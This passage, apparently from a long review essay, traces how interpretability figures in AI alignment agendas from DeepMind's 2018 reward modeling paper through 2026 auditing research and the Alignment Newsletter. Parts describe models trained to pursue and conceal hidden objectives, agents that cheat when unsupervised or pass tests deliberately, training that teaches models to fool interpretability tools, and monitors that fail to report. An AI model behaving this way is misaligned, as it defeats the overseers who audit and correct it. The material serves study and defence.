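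"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" also says that if a model represented its internal states in words, this "might lead to substantially better interpretability", especially for abstract concepts that are hard to show in pictures. It adds that a reward model's representations probably won't match short phrases unless someone trains them to, and that the training would have to avoid "producing rationalizations", meaning descriptions that sound right but don't match the computation. The chart lists natural language only as a way to save feedback and cope with unfamiliar situations, and it could do both without anyone reading a model's internal states.

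Interpretability is also one attraction of keeping the reward model separate from the agent. Leike and colleagues say that anyone who understands the reward function knows "what the agent is optimizing for". They expect the reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than the agent because they think judging behavior is easier than producing it. Even if the reward model proved hard to interpret, the user would still need to give less feedback and could still plug in a more capable agent. And understanding the reward model perfectly would reveal what the agent's training rewarded, but the agent might have learned something else because of the reward-result gap.

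The remaining two remarks come from a comparison with a rival plan, in which a model imitates an expert's reasoning step by step. Asked how many pineapples there are in Denmark, the model would ask itself for the population, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage, and then combine the answers. Leike and colleagues say this plan aims at "better interpretability and greater trust" than recursive reward modeling. They still prefer their own plan on grounds of cost and performance, because imitating experts may not be economically competitive. They want a solution to be scalable, economical and pragmatic.

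In the same comparison, they note that users of recursive reward modeling may comment on the agent's reasoning as well as its results, but don't have to. They say such comments "might be difficult to provide in practice" if the agent isn't very interpretable. So they had considered what would happen if interpretability failed here, and they thought the plan could work without it.

### What breaks without it

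If every one of these hopes fails and nobody can interpret the agent, the reward model or the assistants, the user loses one possible kind of assistance and can't comment on the agent's reasoning. The user can still compare outcomes, with summaries and critiques from the assistants, and the reward model still learns from those judgments. All ten approaches in the chart are still available. Interpretability therefore has a supporting role in the training half of the agenda. Leike and colleagues discuss how to establish trust in the finished agent separately.

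This verdict depends on users being able to judge outcomes well enough. In the agenda's other worked example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper, and an assistant checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reports them accurately. Suppose the agent ran an experiment twenty times and reported only the one success. A reviewer with the full logs would notice, but a reviewer with only the paper might not, and the user would then reward the agent for cherry-picking. Taylor and colleagues' discussion of informed oversight raises the same problem with its example of a novelist that reworded an existing book.

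Reading the agent's internals is one way to recover the missing information, though better logs or a more knowledgeable reviewer would often be enough. It is necessary only when the information exists nowhere but in the agent's computation. Leike and colleagues list informed oversight among the research closest to theirs, but they describe it as building systems that "help explain outcomes". Taylor and colleagues had also wanted the overseer to see the system's reasons.

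Leike addressed this question in an interview nearly five years after the agenda, while co-leading an OpenAI team trying to align superhuman AI (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). Leike called interpretability "neither necessary, nor sufficient" and saw a good chance of solving alignment "purely behaviorally", which fits what the agenda says about training. Leike also thought it would be "crazy" not to try interpretability, since researchers can measure and change every value in a network. Leike hoped someone would interpret a large reward model and discover something new about it, perhaps a bad behaviour that it encourages. Such a discovery would fill the gap in the 2018 chart.

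In the interview Leike separated methods for training a model from methods for validating it. Recursive reward modeling is for training, and interpretability is for validation. Validation should give an independent signal of whether the model is aligned or only pretending to be, so the developers wouldn't train the model to pass it. The 2018 agenda was less careful about this separation. If an assistant interpreted *A*ₖ's internals while the user was rating *A*ₖ, it would influence the reward. Training would then push *A*ₖ to develop internals that looked good to the assistant, which is a form of reward hacking.

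Leike also described a test of whether an assistant reports the flaws it can detect. Researchers would plant a subtle flaw in a piece of work and fine-tune a model to tell the flawed version from the original, which shows how well the model can detect the flaw. They would then ask the model for a criticism and see how often it mentions the flaw. If it often fails to mention flaws it can detect, it is a poor assistant. The fine-tuning can draw on information anywhere in the network, so the test uses the model's internals without anyone having to understand them. Filan's main objection was to the recursion. An assistant could learn to write criticisms that merely sound good to people, and people working with it would then train the next one to sound even better. Leike agreed that this was a valid concern and wanted to measure how much it happens in practice. One way would be to train a model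 to pretend to be aligned and see whether the oversight flags it. Filan also pointed out that the model fine-tuned on planted flaws might learn only what looks like a flaw, and Leike withdrew the phrase "ground truth" for this kind of data.

### Assistants that interpret other models

The 2018 agenda mentioned this kind of assistant in four words, and building such assistants has since become a research field. Leike co-authored an early attempt, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in May 2023. GPT-4 read passages that made a given neuron in the older model GPT-2 respond, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron was for. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's responses to other text from that explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the actual responses.

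OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. A little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones. Even a high score shows only a correlation. Leike gave Filan the example of a neuron that responds to text about Canada. To find out whether the neuron is responding to Canada itself, a researcher has to edit the text, try related topics and see whether the neuron turns off.

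OpenAI presented this work as a step toward automating alignment research, not as a way to help people rate a model's answers. OpenAI said it hoped, in the long term, to detect safety problems before and after deployment. Later projects took a similar approach, and most of them investigate a model after its training. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of colleagues who didn't know the objective to find it.

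In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The investigator found the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts and tended to fix on an early guess. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They reported that interpretability tools and the training data search were key to finding the goal. But they had developed and tested the investigator on this one puzzle, and they warned that the results might not be representative.

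Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much broader test. They fine-tuned an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, into 56 versions, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference, secret political loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess when asked. Their auditor is a language model that works in this way:

1. It talks to the target model and can change the target's standing instructions.
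2. It uses whatever extra tool the researchers have given it.
3. It keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours.
4. After a set number of turns, it cuts the list to at most ten suspects.
5. Another language model decides whether any of the ten matches the planted behaviour.

The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on each target, for more than 11,000 investigations in total. With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded about 37% of the time, though this is less impressive because it had ten guesses. The best tools, which didn't use the target's internals, raised the success rate above 50%. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts and returned the target's responses to all of them.

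Interpretability tools had mixed results. The best was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of targets, it beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours and raised the success rate on opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into labelled features. On models with the same hidden behaviour, its list of the most active features included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", even though the prompts were generic. This led the auditor to question the target about regulation.

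Often, though, a tool produced good evidence and the auditor still failed. It tended to use a tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting, it followed false leads, and it sometimes saw the hidden behaviour without recognising it as the answer. This is a difficulty for recursive reward modeling, which relies on the user and assistant being able to judge evidence once they have it.

The 2018 hope that people could read internal states as words has also led to a tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that trains two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with this tool beat the baselines on an auditing benchmark with a deliberately misaligned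 model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, then tested whether such tools help with behaviour that nobody planted. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They gave a second model the original transcript and asked how likely it was that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also query the first model's activations up to five times, with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools made the predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it didn't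 change when an AI spent a night optimising the prompts and settings.

One likely reason is that the tools rarely report causes. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had an effect. The experiment is a fairly direct test of the assistant that Leike and colleagues had imagined, which would read a model's internals to help someone understand what the model did. It doesn't cover models that are hiding something, and the same kinds of tools had helped in tests with planted secrets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes getting exceptional gains from such tools as an open challenge.

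In the essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, relies mainly on behaviour to measure alignment. An auditing agent tries to provoke the target model into misbehaving, and a third model judges the exchange. Leike calls this "the best alignment metric we have to date", though a very imperfect one. Interpretability helps with the narrower question of how far models behave better because they suspect a test. Leike also says that this is still alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Recursive reward modeling was meant for the stage when they no longer can. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on methods of this kind for hard tasks without clear right answers, and reports little progress.

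## How was interpretability supposed to establish trust in a finished agent?

The training part of the DeepMind agenda does not require interpretability. In a later section on trust, Leike and colleagues assume that training has worked, then ask how anyone could be confident of that, since an agent that had learned something slightly different from what its user wanted might look much the same. They describe five avenues that could help: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. Interpretability gets one paragraph under its own heading.

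Leike and colleagues consider complete trust impossible and would settle for being able to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones.

### A certificate for outsiders

Leike and colleagues' ambitious goal is a "safety certificate", an artifact that gives a third party evidence for trusting the system. A developer could use one to prove that it had acted responsibly or to show that it complied with regulations. A certificate might also defuse competition, presumably because a company that can check how careful its rivals are has less reason to cut corners. It might contain, for example, a score on a secret test suite held by the third party, "evidence of interpretability properties", or a formal proof of correctness that a computer can check.

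The test score and the proof are easy to picture, and a third party could verify either without trusting the developer. Leike and colleagues don't explain what evidence of interpretability properties would look like. The phrase could mean evidence that people can understand the model, for instance that they can predict its outputs, or it could mean evidence about the model's goals or reasons, obtained by interpreting it. Evidence of the first kind wouldn't show that an agent is safe, because people might understand it perfectly well and find that it is dangerous.

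### The other four avenues

Some evidence comes from how the developers build the system. Reward modeling keeps the reward model separate from the agent, so they can check it on its own. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment on nine Atari games that compared the learned reward with the true game score. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. But the tasks that reward modeling is meant for have no true score. There, the developers can only compare the reward model with more of the user's feedback, which may contain the same mistakes.

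Leike and colleagues also suggest splitting the agent into one part that writes a plan people can read, such as a recipe or a business plan, and another that carries it out once the user approves. This would give the user some idea of what the agent intends without any interpretability research, but the user would still have to trust that the written plan was complete and that the agent would follow it.

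Developers can test an agent on data they kept out of training, in simulated environments designed to provoke particular failures, or against an attacker who tries to make it misbehave. These tests are inconclusive if the agent behaves well only when observed. Leike and colleagues list agents that cheat when unsupervised among the failures that alignment has to prevent, but they don't return to the problem when they discuss tests. Keeping the test suite secret stops the developer from training on the questions, but a capable agent could still recognise that it is being tested. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from established principles for assuring risky computer systems and also hold that testing is not enough on its own.

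Formal verification would also cover inputs that nobody thought to try. Researchers had recently verified networks with over a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues thought it might soon be possible to verify practical agents. They wanted proofs of properties such as that an agent wouldn't tamper with its off switch or cause needless side effects. But someone has to state such a property mathematically, and reward modeling exists because people can't write down everything they want. Leike and colleagues suggested that a separately trained model could supply the specification. They acknowledged that a proof would then be only as useful as that model is accurate, and that agents trained to be easy to verify might exploit the model's loopholes.

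*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a later proposal for formal verification, calls for a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. A proof about what an agent will do in the world therefore depends on an accurate model of the world as well as an accurate specification.

Theoretical guarantees would apply to the learning method rather than to one trained agent. For example, a "probably approximately correct" guarantee is a proof that a method will very probably produce a model whose error rate is below some bound. The proof normally assumes that later data resemble the training data. Leike and colleagues report "a dire lack" of such guarantees for the popular deep networks and training techniques.

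Interpretability is the only one of the five avenues aimed at finding out how a trained network reaches its decisions. Leike and colleagues grant that this is very difficult for deep networks, but they see "reason for optimism" in recent work and list six examples: a study by Zahavy and colleagues that mapped the internal states of Atari agents, saliency maps, tests of sensitivity to concepts, models optimised to be easy for people to follow, translations of activations into language, and combined visual interfaces. The agenda gives no results for these examples, so a reader can't tell from it how far any of these techniques could support a certificate.

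### Saliency maps for game-playing agents

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wanted to know which parts of the screen an agent uses when it chooses a move. Their method measures how much the choice changes when part of the picture becomes harder to see:

1. Take the frame that the agent sees at a given moment, *I*, and make a copy, *I*′, with one small patch blurred.
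2. Run the network on both versions and record the raw score it gives each possible action. Call these two lists of scores π(*I*) and π(*I*′).
3. Calculate the saliency of the patch as *S* = ½‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖², which is half the squared distance between the two lists.
4. Repeat this for patches all over the screen and display the results as a coloured overlay on the game.

They blurred the patch because covering it with a grey square would add new edges, and the network might react to those.

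Their most relevant experiment for a certificate concerned agents that do well for the wrong reasons. The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert player, and added a strip of pixels at the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most likely move. An agent could score well by reading the strip and ignoring the game. A control group trained on frames where the strip was random, so it had to learn from the game itself. All the agents played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by their play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

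Saliency maps also helped people who weren't experts. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one that relied on the hints and a control agent, and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 48.4% chose the agent that relied on the hints and 35.5% chose the control agent. With saliency maps added, 25.8% chose the agent that relied on the hints and 58.1% chose the control agent.

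Here interpretability revealed a flaw that the test score did not. But the researchers had planted the flaw themselves, and it appeared as a bright patch at the edge of the screen, unrelated to the game. Most of what people want to know about an agent is harder to read from a map. Watching their Pong agent, Greydanus and colleagues thought that it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that it responded to little besides its own paddle while it prepared the shot. They concluded that it had memorised a sequence of moves that worked against one predictable opponent, which is plausible but is an inference from the maps.

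Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers checked inferences like this. In 90 papers they found 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about agents, and only three came with further experiments. They also objected that some of the claims could not be tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver in Seaquest but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

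They then tested three claims of their own on versions of Atari games whose state a researcher can change directly. If an explanation is right, changing the game should change the map in a predictable way.

- In Breakout, players knock a tunnel through a wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways or mirrored the screen, the highlighting didn't follow it. It seemed to depend on the location.
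- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. They fixed the score, counted it down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, while the maps stayed much the same.
- Enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached, as though the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Measurements showed no substantial correlation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it.

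Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them. They recommend that researchers state a claim in three parts: what is salient, what the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. Researchers should then test the claim by changing the game. This is good advice for anyone preparing a certificate, but the third party would then be relying mainly on experiments, with the map used only to help choose which ones to run. Those experiments need a simulator whose state the researchers can control.

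### Testing for a concept

People don't think in pixels, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted explanations in terms of concepts such as "striped". Their method, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures whether a concept that the user has chosen influences a network's decisions. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher would proceed as follows:

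1. Collect some pictures of striped things and some random pictures. In one case 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, *v*, points toward "striped".
4. For each zebra picture *x*, calculate *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*, where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations and *h* turns them into the network's score for "zebra". *S* is positive if a small push toward "striped" raises the zebra score.
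5. Report the fraction of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive.

Even a set of unrelated pictures produces a direction, and therefore a meaningless result. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

The researchers tested TCAV on networks where they could establish the right answer independently. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. A network could learn to recognise the object or to read the caption, so the researchers removed the captions and checked whether its accuracy fell. TCAV's results closely matched this check. For example, the networks recognised cabs mainly from the image but sometimes relied on the captions for cucumbers.

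Saliency maps did much worse in the same experiment. Fifty people looked at maps for two of the networks and rated how important the image and the caption were. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These maps used gradients rather than the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, so the result doesn't directly contradict theirs. Kim and colleagues also cite research by Julius Adebayo and others, who found that saliency maps of a network with random weights resemble those of a trained one, so such maps are poor evidence of what the trained network has learned.

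Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In mild cases, the network was sensitive to a sign of more advanced disease, which was consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

The main weakness for safety is that the method can only test concepts someone has already thought of. An inspector could collect situations in which nobody is watching and test whether that concept affects an agent's choices, but only if they already suspected that the agent cheats when unsupervised. The method also measures the effect of small changes in one direction, so it could miss a concept that matters only in combination with others. Its results also depend on the example pictures, which a dishonest developer could exploit. *Making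 Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes adversarial attacks on concept-based tools, including TCAV. An inspector would have to choose the examples and keep them secure for the result to count as evidence.

### Models that people can follow

Developers can look for a model that is easy to understand instead of explaining a finished network. This would give them evidence that the model is interpretable, in the sense that people can predict what it will do. Earlier researchers had used proxies for ease of understanding, such as how few inputs a model uses. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) measured it directly by giving people a model and an input and timing how long they took to work out the model's answer.

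The researchers trained hundreds of decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, and kept the accurate ones. Testing them all on people would have been impractical, so after each test a statistical model estimated how long people would take to use the untested trees and chose the next one to try. Over ten rounds, the participants' times fell. The right stand-in for interpretability depended on the task. On data about whether mushrooms are edible, the search settled on trees with the fewest questions and the shortest paths, while on census data about income it settled on trees that used the fewest kinds of information.

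A third party could at least measure response times again, but these vary a lot from person to person. In a pilot study with online workers, the variation was so large that the method wasn't worth the cost, and the final participants were machine learning researchers. More importantly, the people in the study worked only with decision trees at most seven levels deep. Lage and colleagues ran their search on neural networks only in simulations, with a computed stand-in for the human participants. For a neural network, they planned to show people a small tree that imitates the network near one input, which is open to Rudin's objection to imitations.

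As Leike and colleagues describe it, translating activations into language has a different restriction, which is that it works only on tasks that people also perform. They designed recursive reward modeling for tasks that people can't judge unaided, so translation might stop working where their agenda most needed it. More recent tools that describe activations in words don't have this limit, but in the 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues they were no more useful than a model's transcript for predicting its behaviour.

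The agenda's list ended with the interfaces that Chris Olah and colleagues demonstrated in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They devoted a section to whether anyone should trust these interfaces, and had two main concerns. The first was that some neurons don't have a single meaning, and may respond to both cats and cars. The second was that the methods for estimating how much each part of a network contributed to an answer were unreliable, since an answer may depend on combinations of inputs rather than on each one separately. Olah and colleagues were fairly confident about estimates between neighbouring layers and less so over longer distances. They thought a good interface should at least not mislead its users about the model.

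They also proposed using the interfaces during training, so that people could give feedback on a model's reasons as well as its decisions. They warned that "this may lead to the model fooling us". The same danger arises in recursive reward modeling if an assistant interprets an agent's internals while the user is rating the agent. Leike and colleagues don't mention this problem in their section on trust, but a certificate couldn't be based on a tool that had already shaped the agent's training.

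In 2018, some of the five techniques could have shown a third party that an agent was faulty, but none could have shown that it was aligned. A map showing an agent focusing on hint pixels, or a TCAV result showing a network relying on captions, is a good reason to refuse a certificate. A clean result is a much weaker reason to grant one, because the tool may have missed a fault, the inspector may not have looked for it, or the developer may have shown only the best-looking maps out of thousands. An inspector could use any of these methods to decide which tests to run, but would still have to run them.

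### Specification, robustness and assurance

Two months before the agenda, DeepMind's safety team published a scheme for the whole field that sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. It appeared in the first post on the team's new blog, written by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Vika (2018) announced the post on LessWrong on 27 September 2018, in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. Maini is also one of the agenda's six authors.

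Specification means defining a system's purpose so that it does what its designers actually want. Robustness means keeping the system safe when something disturbs it, such as an unfamiliar situation or an attack. Assurance means having ways to watch and control the system once it is running. A report on the scheme in Analytics India Magazine describes two parts of assurance, which are monitoring, or inspecting a system to understand and predict its behaviour, and enforcement, or restricting or stopping it. Interpretability belongs to monitoring, while enforcement includes interruptibility, the ability to switch a system off safely.

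Ortega and Maini's example of interpretability is a medical system that explains its diagnoses so that doctors can check its reasoning before approving them. This is closer to the Berkeley agenda's explainable decisions than to a safety certificate, because the doctors check individual decisions for as long as they use the system. A certificate would convince an outsider that the agent as a whole is safe.

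Ortega and Maini's three categories fit the agenda's division between training and trust. Leike and colleagues present reward modeling as a solution to specification problems, which they define by citing Ortega and Maini's post. Interpretability belongs to assurance, with the tools for noticing that something has gone wrong, and isn't part of that solution. Assurance still ranks equally with the other two categories. The categories also spread beyond DeepMind, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses them in an overview of AI safety.

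### An "enabler" in 2025

In April 2025 DeepMind, by then Google DeepMind, published a much longer account of its plans, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. The paper deals with two main dangers, people misusing an AI system and a misaligned system knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. Against misalignment, it proposes that developers try to train an aligned model and also limit the harm it could do if training fails, using monitoring, restricted access and other computer security measures.

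Shah and colleagues place interpretability outside both lines, among the "enablers", along with methods for estimating a model's uncertainty and designs that trade some performance for safety. They call it "a key enabler of many other approaches to AGI Safety". Google DeepMind (2025) makes a similar point in a public summary. After describing the defences, it writes under the heading "Enabling transparency" that "All this becomes easier if the AI decision making becomes more transparent."

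Only Tom Everitt and Shane Legg worked on both the agenda and this document. Everitt had also been the lead author of the 2018 literature review. The lead author in 2025 was Rohin Shah, who had written the Alignment Newsletter, and the core contributors included Neel Nanda, whose team had worked out how a small network does modular addition. The change in authors may help explain why interpretability now received about ten pages, up from a single paragraph in 2018.

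Those pages are far more specific about what interpretability is for. Shah and colleagues describe six uses and ask how confident people would have to be in a tool's findings for each one.

| Use | What interpretability would contribute | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment evaluation | Looking for deception that tests of behaviour might miss | Any helps, but high if a safety argument relies on it |
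| Faithful reasoning | Checking that a model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer | Even low helps |
| Debugging | Finding the cause of a failure that someone has observed | Low |
| Monitoring | Flagging bad behaviour while the system is in use | Low for cheap monitors, high for very reliable ones |
| Red teaming | Guiding people who search for inputs that make the model fail | Low |
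| Amplified oversight | Telling an overseer more about why the model gave its answer | Less important than a tool the model can't learn to fool |

They give low confidence to five of the available tools, including sparse autoencoders and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept in a model's activations. TCAV also begins by training such a classifier. They give medium confidence to two methods that intervene on parts of the network and observe the effect, and high confidence to none. By their own account, interpretability in 2025 was good enough to generate ideas about what might be wrong with a model, but "very far" from supporting a decision that the model was safe. Atrey and colleagues had reached much the same verdict on saliency maps in 2019. Shah and colleagues mention a use for saliency that fits this verdict: highlighting the most influential words could cut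 by 35% the time people need to find inputs that fool a model.

The successor to the safety certificate is the "safety case", a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds for misalignment:

- Inability: tests show that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it were trying to.
- Control: if the model did something harmful, its overseers would notice and stop it in time.
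- Incentives: the training process would have produced a model with the intended goal.
- Understanding: people have analysed the model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs.

The last of these is the certificate by interpretability that Leike and colleagues had hinted at, and Shah and colleagues say they are "currently far from any such safety case". The researchers saw reason for optimism in 2018, but in 2025 they called interpretability research "quite nascent" and said it needed more basic science. The earlier warning about training against interpretability tools has become explicit advice, and Shah and colleagues say such training makes the tools untrustworthy for assurance.

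The other ways of establishing trust changed more than interpretability did. Testing has expanded to include "stress tests", in which a team tries to show that some assumption behind the safety plan is false. Models that write out their reasoning offer a counterpart to the plan that a user could read before the agent acts. Shah and colleagues report that monitors that read this reasoning catch cheating better than monitors that see only actions, though the written reasoning may not be faithful. Formal methods have become a long-term bet, outside the main approach. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2030, so they favoured methods that developers could apply quickly to existing systems.

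Interpretability still has a supporting role in 2025, judged by how much depends on it. If it failed, DeepMind could still use AI assistants to help people judge a model's outputs, train on a wide range of difficult cases, monitor what the model does and writes, and restrict its access. Interpretability comes closest to a core role in alignment evaluation. Shah and colleagues say that behaviour alone can't settle whether a system is aligned, because a misaligned one may deliberately pass the tests, and the worst-case argument for interpretability starts from this problem.

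In the near term, they rely on arguments that don't require an answer to that question. They consider an inability case appropriate for the models of 2025 but warn that it may soon stop applying. A control case could then replace it. It would have to hold up even if the AI monitors were misaligned and chose not to report what they saw, but it wouldn't have to establish the model's goals. The 2018 certificate was meant to convince an outsider that an agent was aligned, whereas inability and control cases would let a developer use a model without knowing whether it is aligned.

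## How did the Alignment Newsletter sort and weigh interpretability papers?

Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, summarised the field's output each week in the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 and 2019. He started it as a PhD student at Berkeley, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. The literature review and the DeepMind agenda each give one considered view of the field, whereas the newsletter shows hundreds of small decisions about which papers to include, where to file them and how much to write about each.

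### The spreadsheet behind the email

The newsletter grew out of a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding new papers for each other. Shah already collected papers and wrote notes on them, so he offered to do it alone. He sent trial issues within the centre for nearly two months, then sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018.

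Shah told readers to think of him as someone who keeps a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and sends out a weekly list of changes to it. He could usually decide in about five minutes whether a paper or post was worth including. If it was, he added a row with a category, usually a summary, and often an opinion. A script turned the new rows into an email, with the most important items at the top under "Highlights" and the rest grouped by category.

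At first the summaries were meant to help researchers decide what to read. Later Shah made some of them detailed enough to replace the paper. *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018), from May, took two minutes to read, and *Alignment Newsletter #13* (Shah, 2018), from the start of July, took ten.

In its first year, the Alignment Newsletter gained a specialist writer for robustness but not for interpretability. Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue. Richard Ngo had been writing summaries on various topics since September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. Ngo and Hendrycks together added between two and five hours a week. Cody Wild joined in April 2019, the month Shah announced a review of the newsletter's first year in issue 53. The newsletter had 889 subscribers by then, although Shah estimated that no more than about 200 researchers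 worked on AI safety and policy.

Shah acknowledged limits to his coverage. The spreadsheet had no papers from before 2018 and best covered the subfields he knew most about. He often skipped good work on agent foundations (mathematical theory about what an ideal agent would be) because he found it hard to understand. The website that had been his main source of academic papers had almost stopped giving him useful suggestions. That probably hurt his coverage of interpretability more than most topics, since much interpretability research appeared at machine learning conferences and not on the forums where alignment researchers posted.

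He also had a policy of avoiding strong criticism of particular pieces of research, and kept his sharper disagreements for conversations, forum comments and the version he circulated inside the centre. Where his opinion in the newsletter is lukewarm, his actual view may therefore have been more negative.

The danger Shah took most seriously was that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so a belief might spread because it had appeared there, and each reader would then become more confident in it because everyone else held it too. He wasn't very worried, because one idea among so many would be easy to forget, and he doubted that researchers would adopt a whole outlook just because their colleagues had. As an example, he had often repeated his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that picture was still common among researchers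 after a year of newsletters. If Shah couldn't shift opinion on that, his thin coverage of interpretability probably didn't do much to shape the field's priorities either.

### Two summaries in about eighty

Shah published no tally by topic, so the figures here come from a hand count of seven issues: one each from June, July and November 2018, two from December 2018, and one each from February and April 2019. This is a convenience sample with nothing from the second half of 2019, so it gives only a rough idea of proportions.

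The seven issues contain about 80 substantial summaries of papers and posts, and two of them are about interpretability. One is Shah's summary of a proposal by Daniel Filan, and the other is Ngo's summary of a paper on language models. Neither was among the 13 highlights, which covered topics such as side effects, learning rewards from examples, a theory of human values, trends in computing power and the DeepMind agenda.

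The July 2018 issue had about 40 entries besides news, and two of them were under "Interpretability", a heading within "Technical AI alignment". That heading came after those for research agendas, iterated amplification (Paul Christiano's proposal to build a strong overseer out of many copies of a weaker one) and agent foundations. Both entries were papers listed by title, with no summary or opinion. One was the paper by Kim and colleagues that introduced TCAV, which Leike and colleagues would cite four months later as a reason for optimism. The other, judging by its title, was about measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks, which is closer to testing ability, as *Psychlab* does, than to examining a network's internals.

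More than half of that issue's entries were blog posts by participants in a summer programme for people entering the field. Shah wrote at least a line on each, including several that he said had confused him. This doesn't show that he thought the posts mattered more than TCAV, because a blog post takes a few minutes to read and a conference paper may take hours. Shah said that he spent his time on reading and summarising rather than selecting. He planned to keep adding links to the spreadsheet even when he fell behind on the summaries. A paper listed only by title had passed his five-minute test, but he had not spent longer on it.

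The Christmas 2018 issue had no interpretability heading. The newsletter used a heading only when it had something to put under it, so there may just have been no interpretability papers to include that week.

The newsletter's issue titles give a second measure for the rest of 2019. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter*, lists all 173 issues. Up to April 2019 most titles give little more than a number and sometimes a date, but from issue 54 onwards each names one or two leading topics. None of the 25 titles from issue 54 to issue 78, at the end of 2019, mentions interpretability. Four mention robustness, another mentions adversarial examples, two are about policy and regulation, and two are about trained models that pursue an objective of their own.

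Of the 95 titles that followed, up to July 2022, five are about interpretability, or about one in nineteen. The first, in 2020, announced the hypotheses of the Circuits project, in which Chris Olah and others traced how neurons combine to detect things like curves. Even if that had been the rate all along, 25 issues in a row would have no interpretability title about a quarter of the time. The titles are fairly good evidence that interpretability was never one of the newsletter's main subjects, but only weak evidence that its standing changed after 2019.

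### What the opinions valued

Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. People write papers about ideas they believe in, so readers benefit from the view of a researcher who wasn't involved. The opinions are also the best evidence of what he and Ngo thought interpretability was for.

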